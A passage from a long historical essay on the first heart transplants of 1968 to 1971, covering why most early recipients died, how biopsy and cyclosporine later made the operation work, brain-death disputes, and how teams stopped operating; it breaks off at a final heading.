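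On 7 May 1968, the New Zealand newspaper The Press printed two heart transplant cases side by side. *Transplant Fatality* (1968) reported that Joseph Rizor, a 40-year-old carpenter at Stanford, had died of lung failure a few days after receiving a new heart. The heart had worked perfectly, and doctors saw no sign of rejection. In London, Ross's patient Frederick West had winked at his wife through a glass partition and eaten solid food two days after surgery. A surgeon could read both stories as good news about the operation itself. West died in the middle of June. By then Zerbini had operated in São Paulo, and his patient died about a week after West.

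The delay explains the spring of 1968 better than the autumn. When Šiška operated on 9 July, an American newspaper counted 7 survivors among the 24 earlier recipients. Yet surgeons did about 80 more transplants before the end of the year, and the pace rose from three or four a month to about thirteen. Most of the teams that operated in 1968 therefore started or continued when newspaper readers could know that most of the early patients had died.

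The causes of those deaths may help explain why the deaths did not deter more surgeons. Washkansky had died of pneumonia, Roblain of a blood clot, Rizor of lung failure and Šiška's patient of bleeding. Each death looked like a separate misfortune that another team might avoid by choosing a healthier patient or sewing more carefully, and few seemed to show that the operation itself could not yet work.

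The surviving patients also gave reason for hope. Six of the first 25 recipients lived for more than four months, and all six were alive in early July. Blaiberg had gone home. At a transplant congress in New York that autumn, Time found that all the best-known teams had turned to a newer treatment, antilymphocyte globulin. A surgeon could believe that the earlier patients had died because they had not received it. Peter Medawar, the British biologist whose work had explained why the body rejects grafts, called the substance archaic, and some patients could not tolerate it for more than a few weeks or months. But Richard Lillehei, Walton's brother, who had lost all three of his pancreas recipients to infection, still told the congress that surgeons knew enough to go ahead.

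### A race, or the only treatment on offer?

Stanford Medicine's *Magical moment* describes a race before December 1967 to perform the first human heart transplant, and says people expected Shumway to win. It is less clear that the dozens of teams that followed were also racing, since they could be first only in a country or region.

The wish to be first in a country cannot account for most of the operations. In the United States, Kantrowitz had done the first transplant in December 1967 and Shumway the first in an adult on 6 January 1968. American surgeons kept operating after that, and did more than half of the world's heart transplants up to May 1969. Sen and Zerbini also operated again after their own national firsts. National pride probably influenced when a team operated and how it presented itself afterward more than whether it operated. Some surgeons may still have wanted to be first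 in their city, or not to be left out, but there is little direct evidence about that.

Many surgeons did only one transplant, which fits either reading. Some may have wanted their name on the list and had no reason to continue after that. Others may have tried to save a dying patient, failed, and decided not to put another through it. We cannot tell from the number of these surgeons alone which was more common.

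The surgeons' own statements don't settle the question either. In San Francisco in March 1968, Barnard refused to observe a proposed pause in transplants. He argued that a doctor must do everything he can to save life, restore health or at least relieve suffering, and that Blaiberg could now shave and sit up to feed himself. On the same tour he told the senators that their surgeons would never catch up with him. He may well have meant both statements. He also tried to help his rival Shumway. When he could not reach Shumway by telephone in January, he asked the television anchorman Walter Cronkite to pass on a message about immunosuppression, and the two surgeons then spoke. We should be careful both when surgeons describe their work as a duty to the patient and when journalists describe it as a contest, because each group had good reason to present it that way.

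Barnard's example can explain why so many hospitals began within a few months of each other. The wish to save patients cannot explain this by itself, because people were dying of heart failure in 1964 just as they were in 1968. Barnard's example could have persuaded surgeons by showing that a transplanted human heart would work, or by showing how famous a transplant could make the surgeon. Zerbini's decision fits both explanations. On the day he made it, he knew that a human heart had started beating in another man's chest, and the news was in the headlines of São Paulo's *Jornal da Tarde*.

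## Why did most patients die, and what later made the operation work?

Zerbini's first patient in São Paulo died of rejection. His third died of an infection that, according to Stolf, began where the surgeons had connected the heart-lung machine to an artery in his leg. Recipients elsewhere died in the same two ways. At the Montreal symposium in June 1969, the Houston and Stanford teams both listed their patients' causes of death, published in *La transplantation cardiaque*:

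| Cause of death | Houston (Cooley) | Stanford (Shumway) |
|---|---|---|
| Acute rejection | 3 | 2 |
| Rejection combined with drug toxicity | 0 | 2 |
| Chronic rejection | 5 | 0 |
| Infection | 5 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

Rejection played a part in half of these 24 deaths. Infection probably killed more patients than the table suggests, because Stanford's list has no entry for it. Masarone and colleagues recount that Stanford's first recipient, Michael Kasperak, had kidney failure, needed emergency surgery on his gallbladder and for internal bleeding, and died on the fifteenth day with a bacterial infection. The Stanford team presumably counted him among its two deaths from surgical complications. Of its other two patients, one died of a stroke and the other of hepatitis.

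### Why doctors could not find the right dose

Rejection begins when white blood cells called T lymphocytes recognize the donor's antigens. The lymphocytes multiply, enter the heart and kill muscle cells, and antibodies may also damage the blood vessels. Doctors in 1968 had three drugs to interrupt this process, but all three also weakened the patient's defenses against infection.

Azathioprine prevents cells from copying their DNA, so lymphocytes cannot multiply. But it does the same to other dividing cells, including the bone marrow cells that produce bacteria-fighting white cells. Steroids reduce inflammation and make most kinds of white cells less active. Antilymphocyte globulin destroys lymphocytes, whether they are attacking the new heart or a virus.

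Barnard described his drug schedule to the symposium. He gave 500 milligrams of prednisolone, a steroid, on the day of surgery and reduced the dose by 100 milligrams a day until the fifth day. He then lowered it gradually to 30 milligrams, which the patient took for the rest of the first year. He gave as much azathioprine as the patient could tolerate, checking the white cell count and the liver, and antilymphocyte globulin for three months. He thought heart recipients needed especially strong treatment at first because they had not had chronic kidney failure, which weakens a kidney patient's immune system before surgery.

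Kidney surgeons had not solved rejection either. As many as 60 percent of kidney recipients on azathioprine and steroids had an acute rejection in the first year, according to *A review of landmark studies on maintenance immunosuppressive regimens in kidney transplantation*.

Doctors could suppress the immune system too little or too much, as two cases suggest. In January 1969 Hardy, who had used the chimpanzee heart five years earlier, transplanted a human one. He gave his patient all three drugs in what he considered the best possible way. The man died of a brain hemorrhage on the seventh day, and the autopsy showed that his immune system was already destroying the heart. One of Cooley's patients lived nine weeks, then died of a massive herpes infection followed by pneumonia. Hardy's patient needed more immunosuppression and Cooley's probably needed less, but no test could have shown this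 in time. Some patients may have had no right dose, because the amount needed to save the heart was enough to let an infection kill them.

### How doctors recognized rejection, often too late

A doctor who noticed rejection early could have treated it with a short course of drugs. But in 1968 nobody could examine the heart muscle of a living recipient without opening the chest again, so doctors had to infer rejection from how the heart was working.

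They relied mainly on the drop in electrocardiogram voltage that Shumway and Lower had found in dogs. The signal weakens because a heart being rejected swells with fluid. The Stanford team recorded the signal twice a day for the first two weeks and marked the patient's skin so the electrodes always went in the same place. The team also used ultrasound to see whether the heart wall was thickening. Lower, who by then led the team in Richmond, found that the voltage fell in all seven rejection episodes among his four patients.

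But the voltage on an electrocardiogram can also fall when fluid collects around the heart after surgery, which is far less dangerous than rejection. Lower therefore suggested leaving a wire electrode on the heart. Missing a rejection was more dangerous than a false alarm. Masarone and colleagues write that electrocardiograms could reveal severe damage but not a mild loss of function, so rejection might be well under way before doctors detected it.

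The teams disagreed about how much harm this delay did. Barnard said that his patients never fully regained the condition they were in before a rejection episode. The Stanford team reported reversing 19 episodes and seeing no sign of lasting damage in its surviving patients. It may have caught rejection earlier because it measured so often, but it judged the damage by the same indirect signs and could have missed small scars.

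Barnard tried to prevent rejection instead of waiting for it. From the fortieth day he gave Petrus Smith, the tennis player, an extra 200 milligrams of prednisolone once a week. The voltage rose and did not fall below its starting level again. This was encouraging, but Smith was only one patient, and giving everyone extra steroids would raise the risk of infection in patients who were not rejecting their hearts.

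Lower also gave the symposium a rule for reading lung X-rays, which might have saved Washkansky. Rejection weakens the right side of the heart first, so less blood reaches the lungs and they look unusually clear on an X-ray. Shadows on the lungs are therefore more likely to come from an infection or a clot than from rejection, which Barnard had suspected in Washkansky's case.

### Lung pressure, damaged hearts and poor matches

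Neither rejection nor infection can explain most of the deaths in the first days. Some patients died because their failing hearts had changed the arteries in their lungs. When the left side of a heart fails, blood backs up into the lungs and raises the pressure in their arteries, which can thicken and stiffen permanently over the years. The patient's own right ventricle, which pumps blood into the lungs, has had time to grow stronger, but the donor's has not and may fail within hours.

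This probably happened to both of Sen's patients in Bombay. The first patient's right ventricle failed fifteen minutes after the surgeons disconnected the heart-lung machine, while the left ventricle kept working normally. The second patient's autopsy showed several clots in the lungs' arteries and signs of severe high pressure there.

Surgeons could measure the resistance of these arteries before operating. They threaded a thin tube into the heart and calculated

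resistance = (pressure in the lung artery − pressure in the left atrium) ÷ blood flow.

The result was hard to interpret in the sickest patients. If the pressures differ by 20 millimeters of mercury and the heart pumps 4 liters a minute, the resistance is 5 units. If the heart pumps only 2 liters, the resistance is 10, though the arteries may be no stiffer. Lower pointed out that with so little flow, doctors could hardly tell how much of the resistance was permanent. Washkansky had a resistance of 11 units, the highest among Barnard's first five patients. Perhaps because of this, his new heart twice failed to take over from the machine, but then it worked for eighteen days. A surgeon in 1968 could not have reliably predicted from the resistance which patients would survive.

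The donor's heart could also be unsuitable. In one Stanford case, it had stopped for lack of oxygen before the operation, and doctors had restarted it by injecting adrenaline directly into the muscle. It failed in the recipient, and surgeons replaced it with another six hours later. They found a large area of dead, bleeding muscle in the first heart and blamed the injection. Hardy's patient in 1969 was slight, but his donor was large and had an unusually thick heart. The patient's blood pressure rose from 80 or 90 before the operation to as much as 290, and the bleeding in his brain followed.

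Most patients also received poorly matched hearts. One common system graded matches from A downward, and none of Cooley's patients had an A or a B. At Stanford, only three of the first fourteen patients had a compatible match for the ten antigens tested. The patients were dying and donors were few, so surgeons could rarely wait for a better match.

It is unclear how many deaths better matching would have prevented. Cooley reported that his better-matched patients lived longer on average, and that all three who died of acute rejection had matches graded D. Lower found no close relationship between match quality and outcome. Two of his patients had matches graded B+. One was still well, but the other was, he said, the first heart recipient anywhere to die of overwhelming rejection. A third patient began to reject his heart violently on the fourth day, although the test against the donor's white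 cells had been negative. Later analysis showed that his blood had contained antibodies against other donor cells before the operation. The tests of 1968 therefore missed some of the antigens that mattered, and a good grade did not rule out severe rejection.

### The disease that killed those who survived

Patients who escaped all this could still develop coronary disease in the new heart. Lower called it the most ominous threat to long survival. He thought continuing injury to the lining of the arteries made platelets, the cell fragments that start clotting, stick to the lining. Small clots formed and turned into scar tissue, narrowing the artery until the muscle beyond it got too little blood.

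In Houston, chronic rejection, which narrows the coronary arteries, killed five patients between the fourth and seventh months. Morin noted that it had often killed patients who survived early rejection, among them Blaiberg and Father Boulogne, the longer-lived of Dubost's two survivors in Paris. Doctors had little warning because a transplanted heart has no nerves, so its narrowed arteries usually cause no chest pain. None of the three drugs reliably prevented chronic rejection, and Lower concluded that doctors could treat acute rejection if they found it early but would have to prevent chronic rejection.

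Morin hoped research would eventually produce an "antibiotic" against rejection. An antibiotic kills bacteria and mostly spares the patient's cells. A comparable drug would stop the lymphocytes that attack the heart and leave the rest of the immune system alone.

### What Stanford learned from its first 29 patients

Shumway's team continued without such a drug. *Cardiac transplantation in man. Review of first three years' experience* (Clark, Schroeder and colleagues, 1973) covers the 29 people who received hearts from the team between January 1968 and January 1971. Actuarial survival was 49 percent at six months, 37 percent at one year and 30 percent at two years.

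Three patients died within 72 hours because the blood pressure in their lungs was permanently high. Nine more died in the hospital, seven of them from rejection or infection that the doctors could not control. Thirteen went home, and the published summary does not give the outcome for the other four. Those who went home had a 60 percent chance of living for two years. They returned to normal activities without being limited by their hearts, though coronary disease shortened their survival.

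The team concluded that the best candidate was a fairly young person whose heart had only recently become severely disabled and had not responded to other treatment. When the disability is recent, the arteries of the lungs have had less time to stiffen and the other organs less time to deteriorate. Ten of Stanford's first fourteen recipients had poor liver function before the operation, and seven had poor kidney function. Better survival alone does not prove that a center's care has improved, because choosing healthier recipients improves results even if the treatment stays the same.

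Stanford's one-year survival was about twice the 18 percent across all centers, including Stanford, in 1968–1970. Outside Stanford, only about 14 percent of recipients lived for a year. If Stanford's patients had faced those odds, the chance of eleven out of 29 surviving a year would have been less than one in 500. Stanford used the same three drugs as other hospitals, so its advantage probably came from how it chose patients, watched for rejection and adjusted the doses.

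Clark and colleagues also reported that short-term survival improved every year as the team became better at diagnosing and treating acute rejection. Masarone and colleagues cite an earlier Stanford report on 20 transplants, in which 42 percent of patients survived six months and 35 percent survived one year. Subtracting the earlier figures from the later ones suggests that about six of the next nine patients lived for six months, compared with eight of the first twenty. The difference at one year was small, roughly four of nine compared with seven of twenty. There were too few patients to prove much, but the results fit the team's view that it was controlling acute rejection better while coronary disease continued to kill the survivors.

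### A piece of the heart under the microscope

The next advance let doctors look at the heart muscle directly. In the early 1960s the Japanese doctors Sakakibara and Konno had developed a bioptome, a long instrument with small jaws at its tip, to diagnose other heart diseases. Philip Caves, a Scottish surgeon working at Stanford, adapted it for transplant patients. He and Edward Stinson first used it to take a biopsy from a heart recipient in 1972, according to Stanford Medicine's *What happened next*.

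The doctor usually inserts the bioptome into a vein in the neck and watches it on an X-ray screen as it passes into the right ventricle. There its jaws cut a tiny piece from the wall between the two ventricles. Stanford's version was flexible, so doctors could repeat the procedure many times, and in 1974 the hospital made biopsies part of its standard monitoring, according to *Heart Transplant Rejection*. Stolf, who spent more than three months at Stanford in 1977, bought his bioptome from a man named Schultz, who built it in his garage. Stolf used it for almost 400 biopsies.

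A muscle sample is useful only if doctors agree on what it shows. *History of Heart Transplant* (Badoe and Shah, 2018) describes how the Stanford pathologist Margaret Billingham worked with Caves on objective criteria for judging rejection under the microscope. Pathologists look for lymphocytes among the muscle fibers and for dying muscle cells. A few lymphocytes without damage suggest mild rejection, while widespread cell death means the heart is in danger.

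The biopsy made the choice of dose much less of a guess. Doctors could treat rejection before the heart weakened, and they could reduce the drugs when a feverish patient's heart looked healthy. This helped them avoid giving the drugs at the wrong time, though the drugs themselves were no more selective than before.

Biopsy had limits. Each one carries a small risk of bleeding, infection or a disturbed heartbeat, and these risks add up with repetition, according to *Diagnosis of rejection following heart transplantation*. Rejection can also occur with few lymphocytes in the heart muscle. When the last of Lower's four patients died of rejection after eighteen days, the muscle was swollen and bleeding but contained almost no lymphocytes. Lower recovered antibodies from the heart instead. A pathologist looking only for lymphocytes might have missed this kind of rejection.

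### Better antilymphocyte globulin

Doctors also tried to improve one of their existing drugs, antilymphocyte globulin. To make it, a laboratory injects human lymphocytes into an animal and collects the antibodies the animal produces. The animal's blood also contains many proteins that do nothing against rejection, and the patient's immune system may react to them, as Dorothy Fisher's apparently did. At the Montreal symposium, Maurice Carraz presented the advantages of a highly purified product. Purification removes much of the useless protein, so the patient receives more of the useful antibodies for the same amount of foreign material.

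It is hard to say how much antilymphocyte globulin contributed to survival. Another team at the symposium, led by H. M. Kauffman, reported reversing acute rejection without it, so it was not always necessary. Doctors still use a purified form, thymoglobulin, just after the operation, particularly for patients at higher risk of rejection.

### Cyclosporine

Researchers at the Swiss company Sandoz found cyclosporine in a soil fungus in the early 1970s while looking for antifungal drugs. Jean-François Borel's experiments there showed that it suppressed lymphocytes without killing cells indiscriminately.

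When a T lymphocyte recognizes a foreign antigen, an enzyme called calcineurin helps switch on the gene for interleukin-2, a chemical signal that makes T cells multiply. Cyclosporine blocks calcineurin, so T cells still recognize the antigen but don't multiply enough to build up an attack. The bone marrow continues to make other white cells, so the patient keeps more defenses against bacteria than with high doses of azathioprine and steroids. Cyclosporine is still not quite the antibiotic Morin had hoped for, because it also weakens T cells that the body needs against viruses and can damage the kidneys.

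In 1978, the British surgeon Roy Calne and his colleagues reported that pigs with transplanted hearts lived longer on cyclosporine, according to Badoe and Shah. Doctors first gave the drug to kidney patients that year, and Stanford began using it in heart recipients in 1980. The best evidence of its effect comes from kidney transplants. In a European trial described in *Cyclosporine*, doctors gave patients either cyclosporine or the older combination of azathioprine and steroids. After one year, 72 percent of the kidneys in the cyclosporine group were still working, compared with 52 percent in the other group.

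The US Food and Drug Administration approved cyclosporine in 1983. Masarone and colleagues write that one-year survival after heart transplants rose from below 50 percent to over 80 percent after the drug was introduced. Other things had also changed, including biopsies and the choice of patients, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the drug.

### Did cyclosporine alone revive the operation?

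Cyclosporine was only part of the reason heart transplants came back, though popular accounts often present it as the discovery that revived them. By January 1971, Stanford had achieved twice the average survival using the drugs available in 1968, before it had biopsies or cyclosporine. In Cape Town, Dirk van Zyl received his heart in 1971 and had lived with it for about nine years when Stanford first tried cyclosporine.

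The number of operations had also begun to recover. Stolf counts 10 transplants worldwide in 1971, and Badoe and Shah give about 100 for 1980, roughly as many as in 1968. Cyclosporine can explain very little of this rise, because Stanford only started giving it to heart recipients in 1980 and most other hospitals could not get it routinely for another few years.

Heart transplants then became much more common, and by 1990 surgeons were doing about 4,000 a year. Cyclosporine is the most likely reason for the fast growth. Another hospital could not easily copy Stanford's decade of experience in balancing three crude drugs, but it could buy cyclosporine and learn to do biopsies. The drug probably turned a treatment that a few expert teams could manage into one that many hospitals could offer. The earlier advances had made it possible to continue the operation until then, and new teams learned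 from them how to use the drug safely.

### The return, and survival today

Hospitals that had given up heart transplants in the late 1960s began again. In Brazil, Ivo Nesralla's team in Rio Grande do Sul resumed the operation in June 1984 using cyclosporine, according to *A Pioneer of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Zurich followed a year later.

In the 1980s Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and some disabled people, began to tie payment for heart transplants to how many a center performed and how long its patients lived. This gave the United States a way to discourage hospitals from doing only one or two. Few of the surgeons who did a single transplant in the late 1960s could have met such a condition. But a hospital with other funding could still start a program.

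Survival has continued to improve. In the United States, 91.2 percent of adults who received a heart between 2017 and 2019 were alive after one year and 80.1 percent after five, Colvin, Smith and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. American surgeons did a record 4,636 heart transplants in 2024, including those in children. Worldwide, half of adult recipients live for at least 12.5 years, and half of those who survive the first year live for at least 14.8, according to international registry data cited in *Mechanical circulatory support as a cornerstone in advanced heart failure and transplantation*. These medians come from operations done more than a decade ago, so today's recipients may do better.

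Recipients still depend on drugs for life. The usual one is now tacrolimus, which blocks calcineurin, as cyclosporine does, but prevents rejection better. Results are still worse for some groups. Among recipients aged 18 to 24 who survived the first year, about 81 percent were alive at five years, the lowest share of any adult age group, according to the international registry's 2026 report. Yang, Toma and colleagues (2026) discuss this finding in *Young adulthood after thoracic organ transplantation*. Some young people miss doses or lose contact with their doctors when they move from pediatric to adult care, but Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference.

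Doctors have made less progress against the coronary disease that Lower saw in his dogs and that killed Blaiberg. Two newer drugs, everolimus and sirolimus, can delay it, and the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation now recommends starting one of them within a year of the operation.

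## Who stopped the operations, and was it a moratorium?

Most of the hospitals that resumed heart transplants in the 1980s had stopped doing them around 1969. Critics had already tried to slow the spread of the operation in early 1968, when surgeons had done only about half a dozen.

### Three attempts at restraint

Some heart specialists had doubts from the start. In January 1968, Alexander Nadas, chief of cardiology at Children's Hospital in Boston, said doctors might be stumbling into very difficult ethical problems. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Specialists Question Transplant Surgery*, he also thought donors might run short, and he imagined "vultures waiting for these people to die".

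The first organized objection came in March, at the American College of Cardiology's meeting in San Francisco. George Burch, the college's new president, and two other cardiologists, Eliot Corday and Simon Dack, called for a pause of at least three months. They could not enforce it, because the college was a professional society with no authority over surgeons. When asked whether he would observe the pause, Barnard said "No, I would not", and added that other surgeons could do as they wished. Walton Lillehei said that decisions about transplants should be left to the people doing them.

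A three-month pause would probably have taught surgeons little. Blaiberg was the only recipient still alive, so by June they would have learned only that he was doing well. The pause would have ended just before the busiest months of the year.

The Board on Medicine of the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, was more moderate. It considered experimental heart transplants in human patients appropriate, but said that teams without enough experience and facilities should not be permitted to attempt them. However, nobody had the power to give or refuse that permission. *Time* pointed out that Barnard and the two American teams had already met the board's guidelines. Later teams had to judge for themselves whether they met them, and a team that did open-heart surgery every week could easily think it did.

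Senator Mondale's proposed commission would not have ruled on individual operations, though some surgeons feared it would. Barnard told the senators that it would be an insult to American doctors to have a commission control them. Congress did not create one that year. It set up a national commission on research with human subjects in 1974, about five years after the rush had ended.

Hospitals could refuse to allow heart transplants, and a few used that power to set conditions. Kantrowitz's colleagues in Brooklyn insisted that he let the donor's heart stop by itself, and St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney made the same rule. But few hospitals seem to have forbidden the operation altogether. The trustees of Massachusetts General Hospital forbade it in 1980, mainly because of the time, money and equipment it would take. Harvey Fineberg of Harvard's School of Public Health called this one of the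 first times a major hospital had decided against a major medical technology, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Transplant Freeze*.

### How the operations stopped

Renée Fox, a sociologist, and Judith Swazey, a historian of science, divided the first three years of heart transplants into four periods. The first was 1968, the "Year of the Transplant". The second began in January 1969, when the Montreal Heart Institute decided to suspend its transplants. The third was the spring and summer of 1969, by which time the early enthusiasm had cooled and surgeons were admitting to a "guarded outlook". The fourth was 1970, when the slowdown continued. Several surgeons predicted that the operation would revive in its fourth year, but there were even fewer transplants in 1971.

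Grondin's team in Montreal stopped about two months after its ninth transplant, though no government had told it to. The team had not concluded that heart transplants were finished. In his introduction to *La transplantation cardiaque*, Grondin looked forward to another world symposium, planned for Paris in 1970.

Cooley's team in Houston stopped later. In *Transplant innovation and ethical challenges* (Cooley, Fung and colleagues), Cooley recalls that after 15 or 20 transplants it became clear that the patients were not living long, and his group "declared a moratorium". He does not date this decision, but at the time of the June 1969 symposium one of his patients was three days out of surgery, so Houston was still transplanting hearts five months after Montreal had stopped.

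In Australia the change took only a few weeks. *Crossing the Rubicon* (MacDonald 2017) follows the Sydney surgeon Harry Windsor, who warned in May 1968 that a surgeon considering a heart transplant must make sure ambition was not driving him. Shumway visited Australia that month and told local surgeons that they need not wait for others to perfect the operation. Blaiberg's survival also helped change Windsor's mind. He performed the country's first heart transplant on 23 October, on Richard Pye, aged 57. Pye ate fish and chips on television in November and died on 7 December. A patient in Melbourne had meanwhile lived only eight and a half hours after a transplant, because the arteries of his lungs were badly diseased.

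Other doctors then attacked the operation in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. H. P. B. Harvey called most of the world's heart transplant teams "dabblers" and wrote that 97 percent of recipients died within six months. That figure was too high, as the registry in Chicago put it at about 85 percent. Victor Wallace pointed out that the Montreal Heart Institute had already stopped, which shows how one team's decision could be used as an argument against a team in another country. Windsor replied that Australia had a duty to play its part. Australian surgeons nevertheless did only one more heart transplant before the mid-1980s.

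*Life* magazine's report on the deaths came too late to start the halt, though some people later gave it credit. The report appeared in September 1971, when Montreal had been inactive for more than two and a half years. In a panel discussion published by MDedge, the cardiologist James Young says that in 1970 *Life* listed 102 heart transplants, with perhaps two or three of the patients still alive, and that this prompted the moratorium. Even that date would have been too late, because surgeons did fewer than 20 transplants worldwide in 1970. The report may have made it harder for a hospital to resume transplants.

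### Was the donor dead?

The operation also raised the question of whether the donor was dead. Surgeons wanted a beating heart from a patient whose brain was destroyed and who was breathing only with a ventilator. By the traditional definition, that patient was alive. According to MacDonald, nobody on Hardy's team in 1964 had been willing to switch off a possible donor's ventilator.

In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher, proposed a new criterion of death. Doctors could declare a patient dead if he did not respond, move or breathe by himself, had no reflexes, and showed no electrical activity in the brain. The committee said that doctors should repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and find no change. It also said that doctors not involved in the transplant should make the decision, and should declare death before switching off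 the ventilator. Under the new criterion, a surgeon could remove a beating heart from a person who was already dead.

The committee gave two reasons. Patients in irreversible coma burdened their families and hospitals, and the old criteria caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs. Historians disagree about which reason mattered more. Mita Giacomini studied the committee's archives and concluded that the wish for fresh organs had influenced its work. Gary Belkin thinks Beecher was mainly concerned about when intensive care had become pointless. But organs were at least part of the reason from the beginning. When Beecher proposed the committee in October 1967, before the first heart transplant, he told his dean that every major hospital had patients "stacked up waiting for suitable donors". Many of those patients presumably needed kidneys.

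Other doctors were less sure that they could recognize death in the brain. The World Medical Association debated the question in Sydney that month. Its chairman described a patient who had recovered after four days with no recorded brain activity. Delegates also discussed an Edinburgh study in which five patients' brains had seemed dead on the recordings, but four of the patients later recovered. These patients had been poisoned, and barbiturates can suppress brain activity without destroying the brain. The association's Declaration of Sydney did not say which tests doctors should use.

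Such statements could not settle individual cases. Windsor's donor, Brian Sly, was still triggering his ventilator with shallow breaths when doctors judged him beyond hope, so he would not have counted as dead under the Harvard criteria. The hospital required Windsor to wait until Sly's heart stopped. It stopped unexpectedly, before the recipient was under anesthesia. Windsor then opened Sly's chest and restarted the heart. He later received letters and phone calls accusing him of being an accomplice to murder.

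In Virginia a dispute of this kind went to court. Bruce Tucker, a Black man, had a brain hemorrhage after a fall in May 1968, and doctors at the Medical College of Virginia in Richmond thought he could not recover. About twenty hours after he arrived, Lower's team removed his heart and kidneys. His family, which had not consented, sued for wrongful death. In 1972 Lower and the other doctors won on the ground that Tucker was already dead because his brain had stopped functioning, though the verdict did not make up for the missing consent. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton 2025) calls the case the first in which an American court accepted the loss of brain function as death.

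The consequences were more serious in Japan. In August 1968 Juro Wada, a surgeon in Sapporo, gave an 18-year-old man the heart of a student who had nearly drowned. The recipient lived for 83 days. Critics asked whether the student's brain had really been dead, and whether the recipient had needed a new heart or only a new valve. Wada faced a complaint of murder, which prosecutors dropped in 1970 for lack of evidence. No surgeon transplanted another heart in Japan until 1999, two years after parliament passed a law on organs from brain-dead donors. The gap probably lasted so long because people distrusted the doctors who declared donors dead. Poor survival cannot explain it, because cyclosporine and biopsies had made the operation much safer elsewhere by the mid-1980s.

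In the United States, the law was becoming more favorable to surgeons while they were giving up the operation. In 1970 Kansas became the first state to recognize brain death by statute, at the request of the transplant program at the University of Kansas Medical Center. If legal risk had been the main obstacle, transplants should have increased after 1968, but they fell by more than four-fifths in two years.

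### Britain's ban came after the last operation

British surgeons did three heart transplants, the last in May 1969 at Guy's Hospital in London. On 29 May the city's newspapers reported that doctors had "switched off" the heart of the donor, Margaret Sinsbury. A year earlier, a conference called by the health ministries had adopted safeguards requiring two doctors independent of the transplant team, one of them qualified for at least five years, to decide when to turn off a donor's ventilator. MacDonald's earlier article, *Considering Death* (2014), argues that the Guy's case showed that these safeguards were illusory and stopped British heart transplants for a decade.

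Britain's chief medical officer, George Godber, declared a formal moratorium on heart transplants in 1973, according to *Follow Your Heart* (Park and English, 2023). Nobody in Britain had transplanted a heart since 1969, so the moratorium made the operation harder to resume rather than stopping it. Terence English, the book's co-author, was a surgeon trying to start a heart transplant program in Cambridge, and he asked his colleagues for support in 1973 without knowing about the ban.

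English attributes Godber's decision to the poor results, recalling in Transplant and Life's *Sir Terence English* that only about a tenth of the world's early recipients had lived for two years. But Godber had also long worried about donors. MacDonald found that British health officials had known since at least 1966 of surgeons taking kidneys from patients who were not dead by the usual criteria. Godber wanted to keep this from the public. Poor survival was probably the easier reason to give, but the trouble over donors also made a new attempt politically risky.

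A surgeon could get around the national ban if a hospital and local officials were willing to help. In 1977 a government panel drew up strict criteria for hospitals that wanted to transplant hearts, but it offered no money and refused to approve individual operations. English persuaded the local health authority to let him use the existing facilities at Papworth Hospital for two patients. The first patient, operated on in January 1979, died after 17 days. The second, Keith Castle, had his operation that summer and lived for more than five years.

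### Who continued

Cooley recalls that Stanford was the only group that continued throughout. Stolf lists four centers that kept their programs in the 1970s: Stanford, Cape Town, Lower's group in Richmond, and Cabrol's in Paris.

Other hospitals were also transplanting hearts at first. Stanford's team had operated on 14 patients by June 1969 and 29 by January 1971, so it did about 15 transplants in between. Surgeons worldwide did roughly 35 in about the same period, so more than half took place elsewhere, some probably at hospitals that stopped soon afterward.

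Cape Town's transplants were less regular than Stolf's list suggests. Barnard did his fifth in April 1969 and his sixth, on Dirk van Zyl, about two years later, in 1971. Yet in September 1969, during this gap, he was still arguing in public that curbing the operation would be short-sighted. He may have lacked suitable donors or patients, or he may have become more cautious than he admitted.

Lower also continued in Richmond, despite the lawsuit over Tucker's heart. The evidence that surgeons in Paris did too is weaker and comes mainly from Stolf, who knew many of the surgeons but was writing almost fifty years later. Stolf's list is better for showing who still had a program during the 1970s, but Cooley's answer is closer to the truth about who kept operating regularly. In 1980 American surgeons were doing about 40 heart transplants a year, most of them at Stanford.

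### Why so many teams stopped

The deaths explain the timing best. If the roughly 80 patients of the second half of 1968 died at the rate the Chicago registry estimated, 70 to 90 percent of them were dead by the end of March 1969. Dozens of teams therefore lost their patients during the same winter, and each could decide to stop without consulting the others. The teams had begun at about the same time and their patients lived for about equally long, which largely answers Morin's puzzle of why so many gave up at the same time.

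It also fits what the surgeons reported. Cooley gave his patients' short survival as his group's reason for stopping. MacDonald cites US National Heart Institute figures showing that by September 1970, 140 of 165 recipients had died, and only two of those still alive had lived more than two years after their transplant.

A surgeon also needed other doctors to send him patients. Cardiologists could quietly keep their patients away from a transplant team, which gave them more influence than their call for a pause had. In 1969 the English cardiologist Walter Somerville and others recommended that more than one doctor approve each transplant and that the doctors explain the risks with particular care. These steps would probably have reduced the number of patients who reached the surgeons, but the evidence that referrals fell in 1969 is indirect. The evidence is clearer for Britain in the 1970s,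 when two cardiologists at Papworth refused to take part in Terence English's program. One of them, David Evans, objected on moral and religious grounds and never changed his mind.

Donors also became harder to find, at least in some places. Morin blamed the popular press, which had published details about donors against their families' wishes. He wrote that one participant in the symposium blamed this publicity for a shortage of kidney donors at the time, but he gave no figures. Park and English report that donations of hearts and kidneys fell sharply in Britain after Ross's operations. So a failed heart transplant could also leave kidney patients without an organ. English recalls that the kidney and liver surgeon Roy Calne later refused to take kidneys from donors whose families had also agreed to give the heart. The two men were rivals, and this is only English's side, but it shows why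 kidney surgeons might have been glad to see heart transplants stop.

A shortage of donors could keep a team from operating, but it cannot explain why the Montreal team decided to stop, since it had found nine donors in six months. Bad publicity could do more damage where the public already distrusted doctors, as in Japan. But bad publicity did not deter many surgeons in 1968, when the number of transplants was still rising even though newspapers were already criticizing them.

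Cost mattered mainly after the operations had stopped. A planning unit of the British Medical Association argued that heart transplants were a risky and expensive treatment for a few desperate patients and did nothing about heart disease in general, though it denied wanting to discourage or prohibit them. This argument made it harder for English to get public money, but the last early British transplant had already taken place. In countries where a hospital or a grant paid for one or two operations, a team could stop long before anyone had to decide whether to finance a regular program.

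### Was it a moratorium?

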